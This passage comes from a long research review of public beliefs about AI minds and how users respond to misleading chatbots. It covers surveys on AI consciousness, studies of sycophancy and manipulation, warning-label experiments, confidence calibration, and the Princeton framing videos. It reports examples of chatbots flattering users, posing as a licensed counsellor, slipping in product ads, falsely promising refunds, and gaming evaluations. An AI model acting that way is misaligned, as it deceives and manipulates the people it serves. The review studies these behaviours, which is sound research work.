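The first study also found that people who used chatbots more attributed more consciousness to them. Colombatto told the student newspaper Imprint that she and Fleming had expected the opposite, because frequent users might come to see a chatbot as a tool. But in the second study, use of chatbots such as ChatGPT was not clearly associated with consciousness ratings. Higher ratings were associated with use of "social AI" such as Replika and Character AI, which people use for company or role-play. Each step up on an eight-step scale of social AI use was associated with a rating of ChatGPT's consciousness about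 4.5 points higher. People who already attribute minds to machines may be drawn to such products, or using the products may lead people to do so.

### Does a mind make people take advice?

The 2024 participants also answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control how good it was. It differed from the first answer 39% of the time, and in those cases people switched 58% of the time. The advice and the participants were each right 62% of the time, so switching gained them almost nothing.

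People who gave ChatGPT higher consciousness ratings did not switch more often, as we would expect if people rely on a chatbot because they think it is conscious. The correlation was −0.10, and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was a positive one. They did say they trusted ChatGPT's advice in general somewhat more (a correlation of 0.25). A survey that asked only about trust would have missed this difference between what people said and what they did.

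Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 capacities, ten related to intelligence, including planning, reasoning, deciding and memory, and ten related to experience, including fear, happiness and guilt. The average rating was 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who rated its intelligence higher took more of its advice, and people who rated its experience higher took slightly less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people might see an emotional machine as unreliable on factual questions, but that feelings may count for more when someone wants advice about a relationship. The study didn't experimentally change how people saw ChatGPT, so some participants may have rated it as intelligent because they like taking its advice.

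### Is any AI sentient?

The longest series of survey results comes from the Sentience Institute, an American non-profit that studies attitudes to animals and digital minds. It surveyed a new national sample of about 1,100 to 1,350 adults in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and November 2026. Its *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that 17% think some current AI is sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, a difference within the margin of error of about 3 points.

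In the first survey, a year before ChatGPT came out, nearly a fifth of Americans already thought that a sentient AI existed. Hardly any of them could have talked to anything like today's chatbots, so their belief must have come from elsewhere, perhaps films or news stories. Using chatbots has not made the belief more common.

More people saw AI as having feelings and emotions in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the share had returned to its 2021 level. Even in 2023, the change was more about thinking than feeling. In its report on that year's survey, the Sentience Institute singled out the belief that current AIs can think analytically. Only nine of the 93 items it compared had changed significantly.

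Over the same five years, Americans became significantly more worried that AI would harm them, their country and future generations, though they attributed feelings to AI as much at the end as at the start.

### What researchers think

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. By subjective experience they meant the ability to perceive and feel things from a point of view of one's own. Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with this ability existed at various dates:

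| Date | Public (median) | AI researchers (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The public and researchers hold fairly similar views, but they differ more on whether AI will ever have subjective experience. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that it never will, and the median researcher gave 10%.

The public's agreement with AI researchers doesn't make it right, because people who build AI are not specialists in consciousness. But those specialists seem to hold similar views. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, which drew on neuroscientists, philosophers and psychologists, 6% of respondents counted current AI as conscious, while 41% counted worms as conscious.

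### Why the figures seem to conflict

Depending on the headline, two-thirds of Americans think AI is conscious, about one in six do, or people consider this very unlikely. Comparing the survey questions resolves most of the conflict.

| Source | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | July 2023 | How conscious is ChatGPT, from 1 to 100? | 67% above 1 |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | How probable is it that an AI has subjective experience now? | Public median 5% |
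| Colombatto and colleagues | July–August 2024 | How conscious is ChatGPT, from 1 to 100? | 57% above 1 |
| Sentience Institute | November 2026 | Is any current AI sentient? | 17% yes |

A person can, without contradiction, give ChatGPT 5 out of 100, put the probability of subjective experience at 5%, and say that no current AI is sentient. The first answer would place them in the majority that supposedly believes in conscious machines. The same standard would place the experts there too. The AI researchers' median was 1%, which means that at least half of them gave a probability of 1% or more. Reporting that at least half of them see some possibility of experience in today's AI would therefore be accurate, but it would mislead almost every reader.

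The scale from 1 to 100 is also ambiguous. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* describes it as a scale of confidence, with 100 for certainty that ChatGPT is conscious, but someone else could read it as a scale of degree, with 20 meaning "slightly conscious". "Sentience" and "subjective experience" also differ in meaning. Sentience usually means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a system that had only visual experiences would have subjective experience without being sentient.

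Survey results also depend on who answers. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the Sentience Institute's questions to two samples in the same two months of 2024. In the national sample, 17% said that sentient AI exists, 45% said that it does not, and 38% were not sure. On Prolific, the website that both Cheng's and Colombatto's teams used, 11% said yes and 64% said no. The Prolific sample had more education and far more experience of AI: 64% had had a conversation with an AI, compared with 29% of the national sample. Adjusting for differences like these did not reliably close the gaps in attitudes, so researchers can't easily correct a Prolific result to match the country.

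These two samples give a rough idea of how much the form of the question matters. On Prolific, 36% did not rule out sentient AI, answering either yes or not sure. A few months earlier, on the same website, 57% of Colombatto's participants chose a rating above 1. Some of that gap may come from asking about "sentient" rather than "conscious" AI, or from chance differences between the samples. But it seems that many people who would answer no to a plain question will still move a slider slightly above the bottom of the scale.

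### Planning without feeling

None of these surveys included a question about whether a chatbot can deceive. They do show that people mostly distinguish agency from experience, as a reader of a report about chatbot deception has to do. The gap between 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience is very large, although the 59 is an average over ten abilities, and planning may have scored lower than memory. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which people attribute moderate agency to language models, more than to a voice assistant such as Alexa, and hardly any experience.

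Some people also separated intelligence from emotion in their metaphors for AI, without being asked to. One of Cheng's participants compared AI to a human brain that "operates without emotions", and another compared it to a genius friend without much emotional capacity. People can therefore compare a chatbot to a person without thinking that it has feelings as a person does.

A report of deception, however, is more about a chatbot's goals than its intelligence. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) had 1,099 American adults rate language models on 14 capacities, and found three groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together. The first included thinking analytically, being rational and being friendly to humans. The second included having feelings and experiencing emotions. The third, which they called self-direction, included seeking power, having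 motivations of one's own and deciding one's own goals. "Self-awareness" was spread over all three, so it is a bad word to use in a safety report, because readers could take it to mean cleverness, ambition or feeling.

Suppose a report says that a shop's chatbot told customers their refunds were on the way in order to stop them complaining. This is a claim about self-direction, or at least planning, so believing that the chatbot can't feel fear or guilt is no reason to doubt it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction, between autonomy and sentience, and notes that people often think of the two together. According to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026), people may think of autonomy when software carries out tasks by itself, and of sentience when a companion expresses emotions.

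People don't always separate what an AI can do from whether it has subjective experience. Most of the public in Dreksler's survey thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, while most researchers did not think so for any ability on the list. Someone with the public's view might dismiss a report that a chatbot deceived people as hype, reasoning that deception takes a mind that feels and that chatbots have no feelings.

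People also connect an AI's capacity to feel with the danger it poses. In the same survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, compared with 46% of researchers. Yet in the 2023 survey by Pauketat and colleagues, the people who saw the most danger in AI tended to attribute less mind to language models. Both results can be true, since the first is about an imagined machine and the second is about existing ones. People who feel warmly towards chatbots may well see more mind in them and less threat.

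## What users conclude when a chatbot misleads them, and whether warnings help

A single nonsensical reply can end a person's warm feelings towards a chatbot. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people talk to ChatGPT 3.5 and interviewed them about replies that made no sense. Participants who had a computer science background or had used language models regularly took such replies for errors, while novices thought the system was acting of its own accord. Participants had found ChatGPT soothing and polite, but after the nonsensical replies they saw it as either an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to people.

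A garbled reply is hardly evidence of hostility, so a novice who is frightened by one is no better informed about AI. The study was small and used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now an old model. A fluent false answer is also harder to spot than gibberish, so it wouldn't startle readers in the same way.

People who recognize an error in a chatbot's reply may still misunderstand its cause. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students why language models make things up. Most of those who answered attributed this to how the models generate text, but many pictured a research engine that invents something when it can't find the answer in its "database".

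The theory that a chatbot looks up answers in a database has trouble explaining a citation to a court case that never existed. A clever revision of the theory is that the search found nothing, so the chatbot made up a case. This gives users a useful reason to be careful with obscure subjects, but no reason to doubt an answer about something famous, which the database should contain. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a failed search doesn't explain the error.

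The students also described how they catch false answers, and 46% of these comments mentioned some kind of check. About 30% of those checks involved asking the same model, for example how confident it was. One student asked the same question again and treated a changed answer as a sign of guessing, which is a sensible test however someone thinks the chatbot works.

### One reply, several explanations

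In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied replies that mislead people more subtly. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 scenarios based on real incidents, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and said whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

In one scenario, a chatbot guesses a user's IQ and praises them effusively. One participant said she would assume the AI was right and that she was in the top 1–2%. Another called the system a "sycophant" and thought it should tell people when they ask a bad question. A third did not entirely believe the number but was glad to have one. A fourth thought the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

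Only 17 of the 34 recognised this flattery as manipulation, whereas 31 recognised it when a chatbot slipped Amazon products into advice about bedroom lighting. (The overall rate is unclear. Shi and colleagues report that participants spotted 82.9% of the manipulative replies, but also that they spotted about 7.5 of 11 on average, which is 68%.)

Participants also disagreed about why the chatbot gave such replies. Some thought it was trying to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that the model had no inner life but still described its replies in terms of care or disappointment, much as Dennett could attribute desires to a chess computer without believing it had any.

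Shi and colleagues suspect that both of the firmer views leave people vulnerable. People who think the chatbot is trying to persuade them may trust or empathize with it as they would with a person, while those who think it is only predicting text may resist its influence but miss subtle manipulation. The interviews partly contradict the first suggestion, because participants who saw an intention behind a reply often felt betrayed and became more suspicious. Their reaction may depend on whether the intention seems friendly.

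### Who gets the blame

The links drawn earlier between how people picture a chatbot and whom they would blame for a false answer were guesses, but Shi and colleagues did ask participants about blame. When the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it made up academic references, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user.

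The same 34 people discussed both scenarios, so blame depends heavily on what the chatbot did, not only on how someone pictures it. A fake licence number looks like somebody's decision, while a fake reference looks more like a malfunction.

How participants explained the behaviour also seems to affect whom they blamed. One who thought the company had intentionally made the model act this way blamed the company. Another said it was the model's "nature to respond to input". He wondered whether one incident was just a "technical issue" and hesitated to blame anyone for it. This fits the guess that people who think of a chatbot as predicting words are unsure whom to hold responsible.

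Shi and colleagues go further and say that such explanations determine whom users blame. That is plausible, but they did not report how many of the people who saw an intention to persuade blamed the model, or how many in the text-prediction group blamed the company. Blame could also influence the explanation, since someone who already distrusts a company may look for its intentions. When participants noticed nothing manipulative, the interviewer explained the tactic to them, which may have influenced what they said next.

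An earlier, larger study, *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewed 12 of them. "Banal deception" is the media scholar Simone Natale's term for false beliefs that arise from people's own mental shortcuts and the setting in which they use a technology, without any intent by the machine. Half of the respondents held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for misleading answers, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible, and 10% held users responsible.

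About a fifth of respondents blamed the program, even though the answers they had in mind were mostly unremarkable. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (42%). Few of these would count as deception in the behavioural sense, which requires the false beliefs to serve some outcome. Zhan and colleagues recruited only people who had already encountered deceptive answers, so the survey can't show how common such answers are.

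In this survey, people with postgraduate degrees were more inclined than others to blame a program. This difference may be due to chance, because Zhan and colleagues ran about two dozen statistical tests, and chance alone produces a result like this one (p = 0.039) about once in every 25.

### Most people carry on

After a misleading answer, 54% of Zhan's respondents went on using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped using it. People who said they knew a lot about language models were more likely to carry on. In the interviews, most participants said they checked answers when the stakes were high. One solicitor checked almost everything but admitted he would take ChatGPT's reply "as the truth" on unfamiliar subjects.

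Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, found much the same in a qualitative study of 192 people. In response to made-up answers, participants adjusted their trust to the risk, their knowledge of the subject and their intuition, rather than distrusting chatbots altogether. This is reasonable, but the study relied on people's own accounts, and the solicitor's admission shows where the strategy fails, since people are least able to check an answer on the subjects where they most need help.

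Admitting a mistake may even help a chatbot keep its users. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates and found that an apology from ChatGPT was the best predictor that a student would return the following week. They call the satisfaction of seeing a failed exchange put right "repair gratification". However, students who care enough to argue with a chatbot will also receive more apologies, so the apologies may not be why they returned.

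*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national poll of 1,505 American adults that Elon University ran in May 2026. Of the 1,163 who used language models, 22% said they had felt manipulated by one. This figure depends on what people noticed, and half of Shi's participants failed to notice flattery even when an interviewer asked them whether a reply was manipulative. The true share of users whom a chatbot has manipulated could be much higher, or it could be lower if people counted an unwelcome advertisement or a plain mistake as manipulation.

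In the same poll, 66% of users said they check a chatbot's accuracy against other sources, and 73% said they follow its recommendations at least sometimes. These two figures don't show whether people follow the right recommendations.

### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

Lawmakers in California and New York have considered requiring labels on some chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels protect people from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

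The 2,610 participants each described a real conflict of their own to a chatbot, such as a time they had excluded someone. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. After eight exchanges, participants rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or make amends.

The four groups differed only in the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner. A second group read that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth read the same warning plus a statement that this behavior harms people's relationships and well-being.

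The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference to any outcome. The table shows the effects of the other two banners, compared with no banner, in standard deviations. It includes 95% confidence intervals for effects on the chatbot's influence.

| Outcome | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
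| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

All of these effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.18 means about 57% of people who saw the warning trusted the chatbot less than the average person who saw no banner, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

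The claim that labels change perception but not influence rests on the first four rows being statistically significant and the last two not. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the longer warning reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much, 0.09. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had decided to call a label ineffective if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Neither warning meets that standard for belief in being right, and only the longer one meets it for willingness to make amends. The labels may therefore have helped slightly, but the experiment gives no good reason to rely on them.

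Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery influences people through feelings that a warning label does not change. Participants felt just as understood and cared for with a warning as without one. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

Another limit of the experiment is that every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so less trust was always the right response. People who saw the same warning above an honest chatbot might have lost just as much trust in it. If so, the warning would have made people more suspicious without helping them recognise flattery.

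A more detailed kind of warning had a similar result. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for questions about research papers that sets a chatbot's claims beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one (an effect of 0.44), but they relied on the answers about as much. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real change in reliance.

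Disclaimers may also affect who seems responsible. One of Shi's participants said that a disclaimer "puts the company in a grey area". If others see it that way, a disclaimer could protect the company more than the user.

### The gap between confidence and accuracy

The same warning banner appears above every answer, so users can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. The model's probabilities are often a better guide, but users don't see them. In the earlier example, the model gave "Sydney" a low probability, yet a user who gets that answer reads a sentence worded as confidently as the correct one.

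*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well users can tell how confident a language model is in its answers. In the study, 301 Americans each read the model's answers to 40 questions, along with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they took from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

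On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. This ability is scored as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was rated more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The three models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored about 0.6. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did not do reliably better.

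In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People were more confident in an answer when its explanation expressed more certainty, as they should be. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them spot wrong answers.

An invented example shows what matching a chatbot's wording to the model's confidence could achieve. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions. It gives five answers a 0.8 probability of being right, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a probability of 0.4, and two of those are right. So six of the ten answers are right, and the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. The table shows three ways a user might respond.

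| What the user reads | Confidence in the first five | Confidence in the other five | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Score for telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording every time | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The same warning every time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wording that matches the model's confidence | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.71 |

In the first row, the user is 85% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, a gap of 0.25. In the third row, the user is 0.05 too confident about the first five answers and 0.10 too confident about the rest, which averages 0.075. The last score comes from pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones. The user is more confident in the right answer in 12 of the 24 pairs, equally confident in 10 and more confident in the wrong answer in 2. Counting ties as half gives a score of $(12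 + 5)/24 \approx 0.71$.

In the second row, a general warning happens to make the user's average confidence match the chatbot's accuracy, but the user still can't tell which answers to believe.

Steyvers and colleagues found that wording that matched the model's confidence improved both measures for all three models, but they did not build a chatbot that chose its words this way. They showed participants sure and unsure wording on all sorts of answers, then analysed only the cases in which the wording and the confidence happened to match. People might react differently to a chatbot that they knew to be careful with its words.

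On the multiple-choice questions, participants could give their own answers after seeing the model's. Matched wording helped them tell when to doubt the model, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's. Outside the laboratory, people who doubt an answer could look it up.

### Learning which answers to trust

Users might not need labels or careful wording if they could learn from experience how reliable a chatbot is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

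The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so that it was right in each of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. They then used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants had come to rely on it.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Jones and colleagues do not treat the second difference as real, but participants without feedback clearly had not learned to avoid the chatbot that was always wrong. They could not rely on the arguments to identify it either, since arguing for the truth made chatbots more persuasive only when participants had been very confident in their first answer.

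Trust started high and fell when people saw mistakes. In the fourth experiment, which included feedback, participants followed a chatbot's advice 83% of the time and another person's advice 65% of the time. The questions were deliberately hard, and few real chatbots are wrong every time. But if people can't detect a chatbot that always misleads them, they are unlikely to detect one that occasionally does, at least when nobody tells them the right answer.

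Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked for a kind of explanation that could replace feedback. They recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to Indian engineering entrance exam problems that were too hard for the participants to solve. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw different explanations. The share of wrong answers accepted is calculated here from the paper's reported scores.

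| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

An argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Arguments on both sides made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

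The evidence is weaker than Palod and colleagues suggest when they call this the only explanation that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning text led to just as many correct judgements. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so the six-point lead over people who saw no explanation could easily be due to chance. This kind of explanation deserves a larger trial, particularly since it would be easy to add to a real chatbot.

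Most earlier attempts had the same weakness as a general warning. Palod and colleagues cite a comparison of several interventions that made people rely less on bad advice but did not make them better at choosing when to rely on a chatbot. They also cite an experiment in which sources and visible inconsistencies reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Users can notice an inconsistency without knowing the subject, but their beliefs about chatbots may affect whether they act on it. People relied less on inconsistent answers after watching a video by Chen, Kim and colleagues that presented language models as machines.

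## The Princeton video experiments: machine, tool or companion

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, made that video and two others to test whether a short message can change what people believe about language models. They assigned people to the videos at random, so differences between the groups afterwards most likely came from the videos. They ran two experiments, in November 2024 and August 2025, and registered their plans for both in advance.

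### Three videos

Each video was based on one of Dennett's stances and lasted under five minutes. All three had the same narrator, similar openings and endings, and a passage on how models learn from enormous amounts of text, but the rest of their content differed.

The machine video explained next-word prediction. The narrator asked viewers to complete "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." and pointed out the clues they would use, such as "summer", which narrows the likely places. A model uses clues like these to predict a word such as "beach" or "waterpark".

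The tool video listed uses, such as summarising a text or practising for a job interview, and gave tips. For example, a question about the top tourist attractions in Paris gets a better answer than "tell me about Paris".

In the companion video, the narrator presented language models as a remedy for loneliness. The narrator said that talking to one was like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and called models "social and intelligent beings". This video showed the model as a robot, while the other two showed it as a box.

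The videos differed in much more than framing. One taught a mechanism, one gave practical advice, and one made claims about caring and understanding that many researchers would reject. The experiment can show that the companion video changed beliefs, but not whether the change came from the claims, the warm language or the robot.

### What viewers believed afterwards

The first study had 470 American participants from Prolific. The researchers screened out programmers, people with a computer science background and anyone who claimed more than basic knowledge of AI. A fourth group watched no video. Everyone then rated how capable current language models are of 40 things, including doing computations, having intentions and getting hungry, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

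People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for the other three groups. The researchers sorted the capacities into three categories according to which ratings rose and fell together:

| Category | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as feeling happy | 2.15 | 1.62 |
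| Physiological, such as getting hungry | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Average of the three | 2.76 | 2.40 |

Hearing that a chatbot truly cares about them raised viewers' ratings of its emotional capacities by about half a point, but the average rating was still near the bottom of the scale.

The second category, "emotional", is loosely named because it also includes having intentions, holding beliefs and having free will. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, planning and thought were grouped with agency, separately from feelings. In the Princeton experiments, people who rated a language model higher for feelings also tended to rate it higher for intentions. This complicates writing about deception, because a description that makes a chatbot's intentions more believable may also make its feelings more believable.

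The size of the effect depends on how the ratings are averaged. The figure of 2.76 gives each category equal weight, however many capacities it contains. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier report on the same 470 people, Chen, Kim and colleagues sorted the capacities differently and got 3.37 for the companion group and between 2.80 and 2.90 for the others. A plain average over all 40 capacities, calculated from that report's figures, is about 3.3 for the companion group and 2.8 for the others.

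Some of this is viewers repeating what they had just heard. The companion video mentioned five of the capacities: knowing things, having intelligence, understanding how others are feeling, having a personality and communicating with others. Companion viewers rated these 5.12 on average, compared with 4.13 in the group that watched nothing. The difference was smaller but still clear for the other 35 capacities, at 3.05 against 2.66, so viewers also drew conclusions beyond what the narrator told them. Chen and colleagues cite "having intentions" and "telling right from wrong" as examples.

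Viewers were told to answer the survey from their experience "and what you just learned in the video". Someone who didn't believe the narrator might have raised their ratings anyway, thinking they were supposed to. We can't tell from the ratings which viewers changed their minds and which were being cooperative.

### Confidence and feelings

The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings below those of the group that watched nothing. Ratings of emotional and physiological capacities had little room to fall, but ratings of cognitive ones had plenty. In the earlier report's grouping, capacities such as remembering, knowing things and making choices averaged 4.54 after the machine video and 4.58 without any video. So people who had just learned that a chatbot predicts words did not conclude that it can't do much, as one might reasonably fear, though they may have done so later.

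Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 on a seven-point scale, against 4.47 for those who watched nothing). This is a bad sign, at least for companion viewers, because the narrator made claims about caring and empathy with very little evidence. Confidence also rose when the video hardly addressed the question, as with the tips for using a chatbot, which don't help anyone decide whether it has intentions.

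The machine and tool videos did affect attitudes. People felt more positive about language models after the machine video than after no video (4.98 against 4.48), although their beliefs about the models' capacities had not clearly changed. Both videos also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. Tool viewers trusted the models' output more than companion viewers did (4.77 against 4.31), with the machine and no-video groups in between. This is a little surprising given Cheng's finding that warm metaphors are associated with trust. The tool video ended with a line about obtaining "reliable information", which may have increased viewers' trust.

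A researcher who asked only how people felt would have missed the change in belief, because feelings differed most clearly between the machine group and the group that watched no video.

### Scuba diving at Port Royal

For the second study, the researchers recruited 604 new participants, showed them the same videos or none, and asked about ten of the 40 capacities. The companion video raised ratings again, and the researchers found no evidence that the videos' effects had changed since the first study.

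This time participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of "Theta", an invented AI system. The task came from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers picked subjects that few people would know. GPT-4o had written Theta's replies in advance, each about 100 words long. Half gave the right answer and half the wrong one, and half the replies in each group also contradicted themselves.

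One question was whether it is possible to scuba dive at Port Royal, a Jamaican city that sank in an earthquake in 1692. The right answer is yes. These are shortened versions of the four replies:

| | Consistent | Self-contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes. Divers can explore the remains on guided tours. | Yes. The government has completely banned diving there. Tour companies take divers to see the streets. |
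| Wrong | No. The water is too deep for recreational divers. | No. The site is buried. It is also a popular diving spot, open all year. |

Participants read one of these and chose yes or no. The researchers measured reliance by how often people chose the same answer as Theta.

Participants agreed with Theta 75% of the time overall. The video they had watched made no clear difference, with agreement ranging from 74% to 77% across the four groups. Contradictions mattered much more, as participants agreed with 85% of consistent replies but only 62% of self-contradictory ones.

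The drop was steeper in the group that had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%. The 62% includes this group, so the other three must have averaged about 64%, which means the machine video lowered the figure by around 7 percentage points. A difference like this would rarely arise by chance, and the researchers had planned the analysis that produced it. But they have found it only once, compared with twice for the effect of the companion video.

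This extra caution could not have improved anyone's answers, because the researchers made self-contradictory replies right exactly half the time. Someone who can't tell which replies are right should get about 50 out of 100 correct, whether they accept 64 or 57 of them. Participants did worse than chance, answering correctly about 45% of the time on both consistent and self-contradictory replies. Many of the true answers were surprising, and people agreed with Theta somewhat more often when it was wrong.

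Outside the laboratory, a reply that contradicts itself is probably more likely to be wrong. If 70% of such replies were wrong, accepting 57% of them instead of 64% would raise a person's share of correct answers slightly, from about 44% to 47%.

Sources seem to help more than the machine video because they let people check whether a reply is true, while the video teaches them to mistrust a particular kind of reply. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that clickable links made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

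### Why beliefs and reliance came apart

The companion video changed what people believed about language models but had no detectable effect on how often they agreed with Theta. The results don't establish whether such beliefs affect behaviour.

People who gave language models higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta more often, while emotional ratings had no clear relationship with agreement. Colombatto's participants showed a similar pattern when they took advice from what they thought was ChatGPT. In the Princeton data, each extra point on the cognitive scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point in the first study. If higher ratings cause more agreement, that increase should raise agreement from 75% to about 77%, a change that a study with 150 people in each group would probably miss.

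Using Theta may also have changed beliefs. Some participants rated the capacities before they answered the questions and others afterwards. Those who had already worked with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings, both among companion viewers (5.41 against 5.83) and among tool viewers (4.79 against 5.33). Emotional ratings did not clearly change. The companion group was at least as far above the tool group after the task as before it, so the result doesn't quite support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that using a model's answers weakens the effect of the videos. It looks more as if working with Theta made both groups think less of language models. Theta was also an unusually bad system, and the task had no clear effect across all the groups together, so this result needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

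Cognitive ratings were lower in the second study than in the first (5.22 against 5.58 on the shared capacities), while emotional ratings hardly differed. The researchers suggest this may be because people had become more familiar with the technology. But the two samples may also have differed from the start, because in 2024 the researchers excluded people who said they knew a lot about AI, and in 2025 they excluded people who used it more than twice a week.

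### What this means for a report of deception

Nobody in either study read about a model that deceived people or behaved differently when tested. The machine video made people more careful about one fault, which was visible in the reply.

Deceptive replies usually don't contradict themselves. When a shop's chatbot falsely writes "Your refund is on its way", the message contradicts only the order record, which the customer can't see. Participants who watched the machine video agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent replies, and half of those replies were wrong. Evaluation gaming is even harder to spot by looking for contradictions in a reply, because it shows up only when someone compares a model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in ordinary use.

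The companion video might make people more likely to believe a report that a chatbot deceived someone, since it led them to rate chatbots higher on capacities such as having intentions. But it would presumably do this for poorly supported reports as well as well-supported ones, and neither study tested people on both kinds.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They measured the effect of one video immediately after people watched it, whereas the public hears many conflicting messages from sources it trusts to different degrees. Trivia questions carry no risk, and people may behave differently when they want medical advice or emotional support. The participants were also unusually well educated, which matters for public communication. In the first study, 94% had at least a bachelor's degree.

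### Related experiments

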